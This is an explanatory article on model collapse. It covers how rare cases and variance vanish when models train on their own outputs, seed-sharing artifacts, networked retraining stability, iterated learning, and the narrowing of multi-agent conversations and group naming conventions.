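When developers train models on text or images from earlier models, each round of producing data and fitting the next model to them is called a generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which distinguishes an early stage from a late one. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its outputs vary little and hardly resemble the original data.

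### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a developer trains a model to write practice calls for customer-service staff. In the real calls, one caller in 500 reports a gas leak. The developer generates 1,000 calls with the model, trains the next model on them, and repeats this every generation without adding real calls.

A sample of 1,000 calls contains two gas-leak calls on average, but 14% of samples contain none. If the next model is trained on one of those samples and copies its frequencies exactly, it will never write a gas-leak call, and neither will any later model, because their data can't contain one. In 27% of samples there is only one gas-leak call, which halves the rate in the next model and gives the next sample a 37% chance of containing none.

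Errors can also raise the rate, and the expected rate stays at one in 500. But a rate that has risen can fall again, and once it reaches zero it can't recover. Shumailov and colleagues show that under these assumptions the process ends with one kind of case repeated forever. The chance that a particular kind is the one that survives equals its original share, so gas leaks eventually disappear with probability 99.8%.

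Neural networks don't copy the frequencies in their training data exactly, and they can produce things that were not in it. This might restore a lost case, but it can also add errors. Shumailov and colleagues therefore list two sources of error besides finite samples: limits on what a network can represent, and imperfect training. In their experiments, later generations of models mostly wrote more predictable text, but they also wrote some passages that the original model would never have produced.

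### The Gaussian case

For a bell curve, the rate of loss has a simple formula. Suppose each generation fits a Gaussian to n samples by maximum likelihood, which sets the mean to the sample average and the variance to the average squared distance from it. The sample average lies in the middle of the sample, so the sampled values are on average a little closer to it than to the true mean. The fitted variance therefore comes out slightly too small:

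E[σ²_{t+1}] = (1 − 1/n) E[σ²_t]

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance, and 100 generations keep 0.99^100, or about 37%.

This average overstates what a typical run keeps, because a few runs with high values pull it up. The median run keeps only about 13% of the variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the estimate unbiased, so the expected variance stays constant, but the median run still falls to about 36%. This happens because the errors multiply, so a fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves 96%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero even with the unbiased estimate.

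The mean also drifts, because each sample average differs slightly from the last. Under maximum likelihood, the squared error of the model's mean grows, on average, by as much as its variance shrinks. Once the model has collapsed to a single value, that value is typically one original standard deviation from the true mean, so it is no more accurate than a single observation from the real data.

A larger sample slows the loss of variance, because the expected variance takes about 0.69n generations to halve when the sample size is n. With a million samples, that is about 690,000 generations, far more than any developer will run. Rare cases get less protection, because their survival depends on how many times they appear in the sample, and many facts appear only once or twice even in a large corpus.

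The other is anchor data, meaning data the models neither produced nor influenced. If one of the 100 samples in each generation is a fresh draw from the real distribution, the expected variance settles at about 66% of its original value instead of going to zero. With ten fresh draws, it settles at about 95%.

### What later work corrected

For the language-model experiment in the 2024 paper, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They gave each model passages from the original articles, had it write the continuations, and trained the next generation on those. When no original data was kept, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 20 to 28 points from the first model's score of 34. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each generation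 also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Shumailov and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2025) fixes one line of notation. Other researchers made the important corrections, questioning both the set-up and the speed of collapse. Discarding all earlier data is the harshest case. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (2025), Vu, Reeves and Wenger call it interesting but impractical, since developers usually keep old data and add to them.

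The speed is also puzzling, because in theory errors build up gradually, yet several experiments found repeated phrases within ten generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced this fast loss in their own experiments to the random numbers used in sampling. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a program then picks one at random using those probabilities. If the developer sets a single seed for a whole batch in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, every text in the batch gets the same random draws. These draws favour certain words at certain positions, and fine-tuning makes those words more likely. If the next generation uses the same seed, the draws favour the same words again, so they appear even more often.

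Liu and Han tested this by fine-tuning StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own texts per generation. The table shows the share of four-word phrases that were unique.

| Random draws | Generation 0 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all texts, same every generation | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Shared by all texts, new every generation | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Separate for each text, same every generation | 0.999 | 0.998 |
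| Separate for each text, new every generation | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The fast loss occurred only when texts shared a seed and that seed was repeated across generations. Sampling error ordinarily averages out across texts and generations, but here it pushed in the same direction every time. After three generations, the favoured phrases were encoded in the weights. One phrase still opened 46% of the texts when Liu and Han went back to giving each text its own seed. The problem also spread between models. When three models trained on one shared pool under a repeated seed, two collapsed and the pool's content shifted with them.

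Self-training was still unsafe after the seeds were corrected to prevent repeated draws. Five of eight models drifted slowly, much as theory predicts, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. One of those three wrote strings of brackets and punctuation, which rate as highly diverse when diversity is measured by counting unique phrases.

It isn't clear how many published results repeated seeds explain. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one peer-reviewed study of model collapse, where three quarters of the texts released for one generation belonged to sets of 54 to 60 identical copies. They did not check the 2024 experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, where a repeated seed is an unlikely cause because the text was generated by beam search, which normally makes no random draws. But beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it drops rare ones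 however large the sample is. That alone would make collapse faster than the theory of finite samples predicts.

### Two models that train each other

Collapse can also happen when two models learn from each other. Gao and Li (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, analyse this for a text model and an image model, which might interact this way on a platform where one suggests hashtags and the other illustrates them. The text model is a list of probabilities over a fixed set of texts, and the image model is a Gaussian for each text. To update the text model, the procedure draws N texts, generates an image for each, works out how likely each text is to have produced each image, and averages the results. To update the image model, it refits each Gaussian to the images generated for that text.

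Each model collapses even if the other stays fixed. Gao and Li measure the text model's diversity as the chance that two texts drawn at random differ. While the image model is frozen, this diversity falls towards zero unless all texts produce the same images, and an update removes at most a fraction 1/N of it on average. If the text model is frozen instead, the spread of the images for text i shrinks in each update by a factor of roughly

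1 − (d + 1) / (8(N + 1)p_i)

where d is the number of image dimensions and p_i is the probability of the text. Rare texts lose variety faster because they get fewer images per update. In a simulation with N = 1,000 and d = 2, the formula implies that the spread halves in about 110 updates for a text with a 6% share and in about 630 for one with a 34% share.

When both models learn, each speeds up the other's collapse. Overlap between the images of different texts slows the text model's loss of diversity. Training the image model reduces this overlap by making the images for each text more alike. It then becomes easier to tell which text produced an image, and the text model loses diversity at close to the maximum rate. As the common texts take over, the rare ones receive fewer images, and those images lose variety faster. With N = 1,000, the text model can lose at most 0.1% of its diversity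 per update on average, the same factor of 1 − 1/n as in the Gaussian case.

Small amounts of outside data prevent the collapse. In Gao and Li's simulations, adding one outside image to every 1,000 generated ones was enough to keep some variety. Those outside images came from exactly the original distribution, which made them the best possible anchor data, but users on a real platform would have seen the models' images before making their own.

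### When other models' outputs teach something new

So far, the loops have lost information because nothing new entered them. But another model's output can be new to the model that trains on it. Vu and colleagues built a model of data flow to study this, with K developers who each have private data, a common store of public human data, and access to a shared pool of synthetic data. In each generation, all K models contribute equally to a new pool, and every developer trains on a mixture. A share s comes from the pool and the rest is real data, part private and part public. (The paper writes α for this share, which in the scalar model is the update rate.)

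An invented example shows why this can help. Two models estimate a quantity whose true value is 1. Model B has private data that reveal the value and model A has none, so B starts at 1 and A at 0. The pool's average is 0.5. A adopts this average, while B averages it with the value from its private data and moves to 0.75. Over the next two rounds, A moves to 0.63 and 0.72 and B to 0.81 and 0.86, and both approach 1. B is less accurate for a while, but A gains information that was only in B's private data. If B trained on the pool alone, both models would move to 0.5 and stay there.

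Vu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. Models that start out biased because their private data cover only some of the features can lose that bias as training continues. Under mild conditions, the estimates converge for any s below 1, but at s = 1 their variance grows with every generation. Calculations with four models show that small and moderate values of s bring all of them closer to the accuracy they would have if they pooled their real data. The benefit is larger when developers rely more on private data, because they can then learn more from one another. The theorem assumes that all the real data follow the same underlying rule. If the developers' data reflected real differences, for example between countries, moving to a common estimate would erase them.

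Vu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, one on science questions, one on school mathematics problems and one on a second set of science questions. They ran the experiments for 15 generations and set the synthetic share of the training data and the private share of the real data each to 0, 0.5 or 1. Without synthetic data, one model had a loss of about 3 on another model's task, compared with about 2 for the model fine-tuned on that task. With synthetic data, the first model's loss also fell to about 2. They describe this as both a benefit and homogenization.

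For these tasks, "homogenization" mostly means that the weaker model caught up. Equal losses don't show that the models wrote the same answers or made the same mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence for learning than for harmful convergence. It may also overstate how much the models learned from one another. Each model generated its share of the pool by completing prompts from its own private dataset, so if the prompts stayed in the training text, the other models trained on real private questions as well as synthetic answers.

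### Networks of models

In practice, models don't all draw equally on one pool. A small model may train on a large one's outputs without ever supplying any in return. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, describe such arrangements as a graph and ask when repeated retraining settles. In round t, developer i chooses

θ_i^t = argmax_θ { E_{x∼p_i}[log p_θ(x)] + λ_i Σ_j w_ij E_{x∼q_j}[log p_θ(x)] }

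The first term measures how well the model fits developer i's real data, p_i. The second measures how well it fits q_j, the outputs of each model j from the previous round. The weight λ_i, which denoted an agent's influence in the scalar model, here sets how much synthetic data count relative to real data, so the synthetic share is s_i = λ_i/(1 + λ_i). In the interaction graph W, the entry w_ij is the fraction of developer i's synthetic data that comes from model j. Each row of W sums to 1, and a model may train on its own outputs.

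The amplification factor β_i measures how strongly model i responds to a disturbance that arrives through its synthetic data:

β_i = λ_i M_i / (γ_i + λ_i(γ_i − h_i))

M_i is the largest effect that a change in any of model i's source models has on model i's training signal. As in the retraining theorem, γ_i is the curvature of the loss, here measured on real data. The allowance h_i grows with the gap between the sources' outputs and the developer's own real data, and the theory applies only if h_i is smaller than γ_i. In the simplest case, M_i = γ_i and h_i = 0, so the factor equals the synthetic share and stays below 1. With h_i still 0, the factor would reach 1.5 if, for example, the synthetic share were 75% and M_i were twice γ_i.

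Wei and colleagues prove that retraining returns to a fixed point after a small disturbance if

ρ(diag(β)W) < 1

Here diag(β)W is the graph matrix W with row i multiplied by β_i, and ρ is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues. If the same matrix acts on a disturbance every round, the disturbance eventually grows or shrinks by a factor of ρ per round. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It applies only near a fixed point, and the theorem doesn't establish that one exists.

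Suppose two models, A and B, train only on each other's output, with β = 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. A disturbance of 1 in B becomes 1.5 in A after one round and 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in B after the next, so the average factor per round is √0.75, or about 0.87. This average is the cycle gain, the geometric mean of β_i w_ij along a closed path. The loop settles because B dampens the disturbance more than A amplifies it.

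The guarantee depends on the graph as well as the factors. If A trained only on its own outputs and still had a factor of 1.5, its gain would be 1.5 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. If both models drew equally on a shared pool, the spectral radius would be the ordinary average of 1.5 and 0.5, which is 1, so the guarantee would again fail.

However, no single cycle in the shared pool has a gain above 0.75. The condition requires every cycle gain to be below 1, but that isn't enough, because disturbances that travel along several paths add up. Wei and colleagues write that the strongest cycle mostly determines the spectral radius, which is true for sparse graphs but can be badly wrong for dense ones.

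Their numerical check shows this with four linear models. One has 1.8 times the influence of the others on any model that trains on its outputs. Half the training data are synthetic in every column except the last.

| Graph | Actual error factor per round | ρ(diag(β)W) | Largest cycle gain | Synthetic share at which the loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model trains on itself | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.556 |
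| Ring with weak links | 0.606 | 0.700 | 0.450 | 0.825 |
| Ring with strong links | 0.582 | 0.674 | 0.604 | 0.860 |
| Fully connected | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.833 |

Connecting the models made this system more stable, because the influential model's synthetic data no longer came only from itself. The stability condition misses most of that benefit in the fully connected graph, because it treats every model as if all its sources were as influential as the strongest one. It guarantees stability there only up to a synthetic share of 0.556.

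The same connections make the models more alike. Wei and colleagues measure diversity as the variance between the models' average outputs. If the links are symmetric, all models have the same λ, and each reproduces its training mixture perfectly, then

diversity of outputs ≤ diversity of real data / (1 + λμ₂)²

where μ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of I − W (I is the identity matrix) and is larger in better-connected graphs. For example, two models have real data centred on 1 and −1, and each trains half on its own data and half on the other's outputs. Their averages settle at ⅓ and −⅓, so the variance between them falls to a ninth. The bound is exact in this case, with λ = 1 and μ₂ = 2. It says nothing about variety within each model, which is what the gas-leak and Gaussian examples lose.

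Wei and colleagues also tested the theory on generative models, using points in eight tight clusters around a circle and CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Four models retrained on 10,000 examples per round, in several graphs and with various synthetic shares. On CIFAR-10, image quality fell as the synthetic share rose in every graph. When the models had different classes as their real data, their outputs generally became more alike as the synthetic share rose, and faster in better-connected graphs. Models that trained only on themselves were an exception, because each could degenerate in its own way and remain different from the others.

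In the experiment on the eight clusters, one of the four models was a generative adversarial network, which is harder to train stably. All four models did worse when this network was directly on the strongest cycles than in a similar graph where it wasn't. Shorter cycles seemed to help on CIFAR-10 but hurt on the clusters. Wei and colleagues attribute this difference to which models are in the cycles.

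These results fit the theory but don't test its threshold for possible instability, because Wei and colleagues did not measure β for the trained models. Falling image quality doesn't prove instability, since a loop can settle at a fixed point worse than its starting point. The theory also assumes unlimited samples, so it leaves out the sampling error that causes collapse in the Gaussian case.

### From small models to real pipelines

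Unlike in most of these experiments, developers training large models keep human text and filter what they add. Vu and colleagues reviewed the published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families and found that developers reuse earlier data and add newly collected text to it. Many also draw on the same sources, such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia, so synthetic text in those sources would reach several models at once. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora is AI-generated. Developers have disclosed much less about their training data since 2023, so the current share of synthetic text in it is hard to know.

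Researchers disagree about how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that sufficient human data can prevent it, but that small, fixed proportions don't seem to. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop generalization from improving further, a result that *Context Collapse* (2026) describes as "strong model collapse".

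The use of one word for two outcomes probably explains much of the apparent conflict between this result and the simulations in which one real image per thousand was enough. One outcome is that a model keeps getting worse without limit, which a little anchor data can prevent. The other is that it stops improving as the dataset grows, which a little synthetic data can cause. A developer buying more data to improve a model would care about both.

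Filtering helps only if the filter can detect what to remove. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse describe how it unfolds but don't explain how to find synthetic text in an unlabelled corpus. Developers can instead select text for quality, whether a person or a model wrote it. Wei and colleagues cite work showing that repeated selection by human feedback can prevent collapse but gradually steers the model towards the selectors' preferences. No filter can restore what the sample lacks, so if none of the 1,000 practice calls mentions a gas leak, the best 500 won't either.

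Synthetic data can be useful when developers choose it deliberately. Wei and colleagues mention Phi-3, a small Microsoft model that performs well for its size after training heavily on larger models' outputs. However, this is a single step from teacher to student, not a loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small students trained this way often fail on rare knowledge, which is expected if the teacher's outputs cover rare cases poorly.

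The language models that Shumailov, Liu, Vu and their colleagues trained had at most 4 billion parameters, and all of the experiments used fine-tuning, which starts from weights already trained on human text. Those weights help keep a model close to human text, and training from scratch would lack them, so the experiments could understate the danger. But they also used little or no human text in later generations, which probably overstates the danger by more.

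The match is closer for AI agents that a company fine-tunes on their own records. If the company refits its agents every week on a few thousand of their transcripts, the samples are small, the generations are short (about 100 in two years), and nearly all the data come from one source. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that training on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than training on many.

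## Loops through messages between agents

Agents can drift while their weights stay fixed, because what a language model writes also depends on its context. Suppose three agents are choosing topics for a company newsletter, and the first suggests a recipe. The second reads that message and suggests another recipe. The third now has two recipes in its context, which makes it more likely to suggest one too. On its next turn, the first agent reads two messages that its own suggestion prompted, and the company's instructions make up a smaller share of its context than before. Clearing the contexts would end this drift at once, whereas drift in the weights lasts until someone retrains the model.

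### Where a chain of learners ends up

Cognitive scientists study a formal version of the game of telephone, called iterated learning. Each learner forms a hypothesis from the previous learner's data and then produces data for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what such a chain converges to if every learner follows Bayes' rule.

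Each learner starts with a prior P(h), the probability it gives to hypothesis h before seeing any data. After receiving data d, it computes the posterior P(h | d), which is proportional to P(d | h)P(h). It then samples a hypothesis from the posterior and uses it to generate data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of a learner holding hypothesis h converges to its prior probability P(h), whatever data the first learner received.

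For example, suppose agents pass along a report about a fault, and each has a prior of 20% that a fault is urgent. Each sends one word, "urgent" or "routine", which matches its belief 90% of the time. The first agent knows that the fault is urgent. The next agent believes this with probability 63%, the one after that with 43%, and the fifth agent after the first with 23%. Further along the chain, the probability approaches 20%, as it would if the fault were routine. If each agent sent three independent words, the fifth agent after the first would believe the fault urgent with probability 59%, but the probability would still approach 20% in a long enough chain.

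The proof is short. If one learner's hypotheses follow the prior, its data have the distribution P(d) = Σ_h P(d | h)P(h), and the next learner holds hypothesis h with probability

Σ_d P(h | d)P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h)P(h) = P(h)

Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It converges to the prior from any starting point if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period. The prior affects every step, while the original report enters the chain only once.

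The result is different if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. Suppose the words in the example matched beliefs only 75% of the time. An agent that read "urgent" would then give urgency a probability of 43%, so it would always choose "routine", and the warning would be lost at the first step. Griffiths and Kalish found that this rule generally strengthens the prior's influence, by an amount that depends on how much data each learner receives. They also extended the sampling result to a large population in which each learner learns from a randomly chosen member. The share of the population holding each hypothesis then converges to that hypothesis's prior probability.

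Language-model agents break most of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires all learners to have the same prior, but a mixed group of models has different priors. It also requires each learner to see only the previous learner's data, but agents in a conversation often read messages from several speakers and their own earlier messages, so the original report can continue to influence them. When learners hear several speakers, the outcome no longer depends on the prior alone. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the method to language models through their prompts, but warns that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

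The general pattern may hold even without exact Bayesian reasoning. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites experiments in which learners trained by gradient descent showed similar dynamics. It also describes a 2007 experiment in which people learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Within four generations, they converged on a rising straight line, whatever relation the chain had started with. The outcome changes when learners need to communicate. In work by Kirby and colleagues, chains produced degenerate languages without that need, but structured languages that could still express many meanings when it was present.

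In *When LLMs play the telephone game* (2024), Perez and colleagues passed texts from model to model. They found that small changes accumulated and pulled the texts towards attractors, which are states that different chains tend to return to. The pull was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. Wang and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text repeatedly and found that the results fell into cycles.

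Errors can also shrink along a chain. When each agent is asked to revise the previous agent's answer, unsupported claims can fall by about a third over three agents, although a few correct facts are lost too. An agent that checks a claim against what it learned in training also pulls the text towards its prior. That helps when the prior is more accurate than the message, but hurts in cases like the urgent fault, where the message was correct but unusual.

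### More words, fewer topics

A conversation between agents forms a closed loop because each agent receives replies prompted by its own messages. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran such loops for up to 1,000 rounds. They use "semantic collapse" to mean both that a conversation explores an ever narrower range of meanings and that separate conversations stay close to one another.

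Kong and colleagues tested five models (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra) and ran three conversations with each. Each conversation was between three copies of the same model, with no set topic. Each agent's prompt included the sentence "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." In every round the agents acted in random order, each writing up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). A separate model judged whether a message was meant for the other agents and, if so, sent it to them for a reaction. Each agent also had a buffer of recent messages and a searchable memory of older ones.

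To measure meaning, they split each conversation into ten-round intervals and converted each interval's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. Within-run diversity is the distance between an interval and the first interval of the same conversation. Cross-run diversity is the average distance between separate conversations at the same point. As a check, two other language models rated the similarity of 200 pairs of intervals without seeing the distances, and their ratings largely agreed with the measure.

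The conversations drifted away from their starting points early on and then stopped drifting. Over the last 500 rounds, their average distance from the first ten rounds was 0.19, with no clear trend. The vocabulary kept growing, however. In the last 200 rounds, the agents introduced 0.70 new words per 100, twice as many as they would have by drawing words at random with the same overall frequencies.

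A constant distance doesn't by itself show narrowing. A group that picked fresh topics from the same wide range every ten rounds would also stay at a constant distance from its first batch. Better evidence comes from measures that don't refer to the start. One is the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of m passages contains. It starts from a table of the cosine similarities between all pairs of passages, divided by m so that the eigenvalues λ_i of the table add up to 1. The normalized score is

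V = (1/m) exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i)

For ten identical passages, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so V = 0.1. For ten unrelated passages, every eigenvalue is 0.1 and V = 1. Five unrelated pairs of identical passages give V = 0.5.

Kong and colleagues computed the score for sets of ten 16-token passages. It averaged 0.716 in the first third of a conversation and 0.696 in the last third, which means ten passages were about as varied as 7.2 unrelated ones at first and 7.0 later. The drop is statistically significant but very small.

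A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, showed a larger change. The effective number of topics per interval fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100, and the probability of the main topic rose from 71% to 84%. This result held for every number of topics Kong and colleagues tried. So the conversations narrowed, mostly by concentrating on fewer subjects, while the variety of short passages barely changed.

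### Compared with people

Kong and colleagues also compared the agents with people on Reddit. They gave each of six questions from the forum AskReddit to groups of three agents, and compared 20,000 tokens of the agents' conversation with 20,000 tokens of human comments. The average distance from the start was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for the agents. The Vendi Score, this time for sets of twenty passages, was 0.56 for people and 0.25 for the agents, so twenty human passages were as varied as about eleven unrelated ones, and twenty agent passages were as varied as about five. Adjusting for the larger number of people in the human threads reduced both gaps but didn't remove them.

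Most of this gap is probably not due to the loop. In a larger comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads, the second message was 0.69 away from the first for people and 0.28 for the models. By the 92nd message, the distances were 0.75 and 0.46, so the gap shrank as the conversations went on. If feedback were the main cause, the gap should have grown. Models that write alike from the first reply would explain the pattern better. Reddit threads also vary more than a single conversation would, because many comments answer the original question independently, and ordering them by time mixes separate exchanges.

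In the smaller comparison, over the matched 20,000 tokens, the Vendi Score fell by 0.015 for the models and rose by 0.025 for people. The 0.04 difference between these changes is a better estimate of the loop's effect than the overall gap, and is about a tenth as large.

### Thirteen attempts to restore diversity

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen kinds of intervention, usually in three conversations of 200 rounds for each model and setting.

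| What changed | Effect on diversity of meaning |
|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of word choice), from 0 to 2 | No reliable gain, and large losses at 2 in two of four models |
| Longer messages | Cross-run diversity fell in three of four models |
| No long-term memory | Cross-run diversity fell |
| Retrieval of more varied memories | Cross-run diversity fell in two of four models |
| Prompts with personas, topics, roles or instructions to vary | No reliable gain, and some losses |
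| Different models in one conversation | Cross-run diversity fell |
| Models with weaker safety training | No gain, and a loss in one of two models |
| Steering against sycophancy | No measurable change |
| Word choice that avoids recent content | Cross-run diversity fell by half |
| Reinforcement learning for diversity | Cross-run diversity rose, but the text became nonsense |
| One, five or ten agents instead of three | No reliable gain |
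| Two other software frameworks | No reliable gain |
| Unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds | Brief shifts, then a return to low diversity |

Temperature shows most clearly that vocabulary can grow while diversity of meaning falls. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Raising it from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36 and GPT-4-mini's by about 21, while within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02 in Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 in GPT-4-mini. But the text at temperature 2 was often incoherent, and incoherent passages differ little from one another in meaning. Within conversations, moderate temperatures generally gave the most diversity. Kong and colleagues warn against concluding that more randomness generally reduces diversity.

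Reinforcement learning has produced the opposite problem, in which a diversity measure rises without any gain in ideas. Kong and colleagues rewarded Qwen-7B for writing messages that differed from recent ones, from the start of the conversation and from what other agents were saying. Each conversation ended up repeating its own meaningless fragments, and because these differed between conversations, cross-run diversity rose. Within-run diversity also jumped at first, but the gain was no longer statistically significant when they measured it from the second interval instead of the first.

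Some other results are weaker evidence about the loop than they appear. One prompt assigned the agents the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper", with instructions to keep different research ideas under discussion. It also gave every conversation the same task, brainstorming AI research. Cross-run diversity fell in three of the four models, but conversations with a shared task should resemble one another more than conversations with no set topic.

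The interventions also had little chance of passing a strict statistical test with only three conversations per setting. Moving Phi-4 to AutoGen, a different framework for running groups of agents, raised its within-run diversity by 0.20, about as far as the main conversations moved in total, but the three conversations varied too much for this to count as a reliable effect. The experiments are good evidence that no intervention worked well across all models, but they don't show that every intervention failed.

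Two popular explanations for the collapse lost support. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, which could plausibly make agents converge. Kong and colleagues shifted the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a direction that cut its measured sycophancy by 58%, but the conversations remained as narrow as before. The other explanation is safety training, but conversations between models with weaker safety training were also narrow, so safety training isn't necessary for collapse.

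### One model talking to itself

In the most important control, a single model read only its own earlier output, and its distance from the starting point again rose and then levelled off. Within-run diversity did not differ reliably between one agent and three in any of the four models. The plateau therefore doesn't require agents to interact.

Kong and colleagues suggest that the cause is repetition within the context. Language models contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If "shared" was usually followed by "purpose" earlier in a conversation, these heads make "purpose" more likely the next time "shared" appears. Each message that repeats the pair strengthens the pattern for later messages.

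They looked for this by feeding conversation transcripts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and examining 759 places where a token recurred. The model ranked the token that had most often come next before as its top prediction 61% of the time, and typically rated it about 50 times as likely as the alternatives that had followed the same token. The strongest induction heads also attended more to such patterns in later rounds, though this trend was modest.

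This evidence shows that the proposed mechanism operates, but not that it causes the plateau. It comes from one model, and copying from context is normal in any long text. Establishing a cause would require switching off the induction heads during a conversation and checking whether the conversation then covered a wider range of content.

The analysis of rare words is weaker. Of the words that were common early in a conversation, 92% were still in use at the last of the 20 intervals, compared with 17% of the rare ones. But rare words are seldom used at any point, so many would be missing from the end of a conversation even without any narrowing.

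The end states only partly fit the theory of iterated learning. A classifier trained on earlier conversations could still identify which of the five models had written the text, assigning the correct model an average probability between 72% and 99%, as expected if each model drifts towards its own prior. But conversations with the same model often settled in different regions and stayed there for hundreds of rounds, whereas a chain that has converged to its prior no longer depends on where it started. The agents' buffers and memories may have preserved the early topics.

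### When another agent's messages matter

Other experiments did find effects that an agent's own history can't produce. *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (Li, Huo and Johnson, 2026) used two identical copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and controlled which one read the other's messages. A program sorted each round's output into three classes: failed output, a class the paper labels D, and everything else. D is an operational label and doesn't measure quality or harm.

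At a temperature near zero, an isolated copy produced class D in about 4% of rounds. When only one copy could read the other's messages, the reader's share of D rose to about 25%, while the sender's stayed at about 4%. The reader was therefore not imitating the sender, which rarely produced D. When the copies swapped roles, their shares of D also switched. When each copy read the other's messages, both had high shares.

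Much of the effect came from the reader's rate of failed output, which was 60 percentage points lower than the sender's at the same temperature. A model stuck producing nothing usable can't produce D either, so any new text might have helped. But the difference in D remained after the researchers excluded the failures, and giving the model more of its own history had little effect.

Receiving text from another source produced the effect whether or not that source could respond. Messages recorded in advance from a third copy raised the reader's share of D above the sender's by 22 percentage points, compared with 21 for live messages. Many experiments on groups of agents can't separate the effect of messages from the effect of feedback because they compare a live group with a single agent, which changes both. Replaying recorded messages to one of Kong and colleagues' agents would show how much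 of its drift depends on a closed loop.

The order of messages can also matter, because each message changes the context in which the model reads the next one. In one example, the researchers sent the same five scripted questions in two different orders. The model replied that vaccines are bad when asked about them last, after four questions about hurting people, but replied that they are not bad when asked about them first.

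### How group size changes the outcome

An interaction effect is easiest to see when agents gain something by agreeing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters and isn't told what the whole group is doing.

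An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues obtained each model's probability of choosing each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups than they could run directly. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his".

They measured a model's bias when its memory was empty and compared it with how often groups of 24 agents settled on each word. Some groups amplified the individual bias. Others developed a strong preference although each agent started out neutral, and some settled on the word their members initially disfavoured. Llama 3.1, for instance, preferred "straight" to "gay" when tested alone, but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". The outcome also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", groups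 from two of the models settled on one word and groups from two on the other, although the models' individual tendencies were nearly identical.

Neutral agents can produce a biased group because of how they respond to what they have heard. Suppose an agent with no history chooses A or B with equal probability, but repeats A 80% of the time after hearing it and B only 70% of the time. Testing the agent with an empty memory would reveal no bias, yet in a group of such agents A would become more common with every exchange.

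Chance affects the outcome less in larger groups. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", neither of which individual agents favoured, groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 did so 72% of the time, groups of 100 did so 98% of the time, and groups of 1,000 essentially always did. A few early chance choices can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so the outcome depends on the small difference in how agents respond to the two words.

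Flint and colleagues describe the limit of an infinitely large group with the equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where x_k is the share of agents with memory k and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting one with memory j. Full agreement on either word is a fixed point. In most cases, either only the favoured word's fixed point is stable, or both are stable but the group's starting position leads to the favoured one. A few large Llama groups never agreed, because neither fixed point was properly stable.

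The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The outcome could therefore look unpredictable in a trial with a few dozen agents even when a full deployment would always reach the same result. By contrast, under Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, a large neutral population would be evenly split, because the learners only infer what others mean and have no reason to agree with them.

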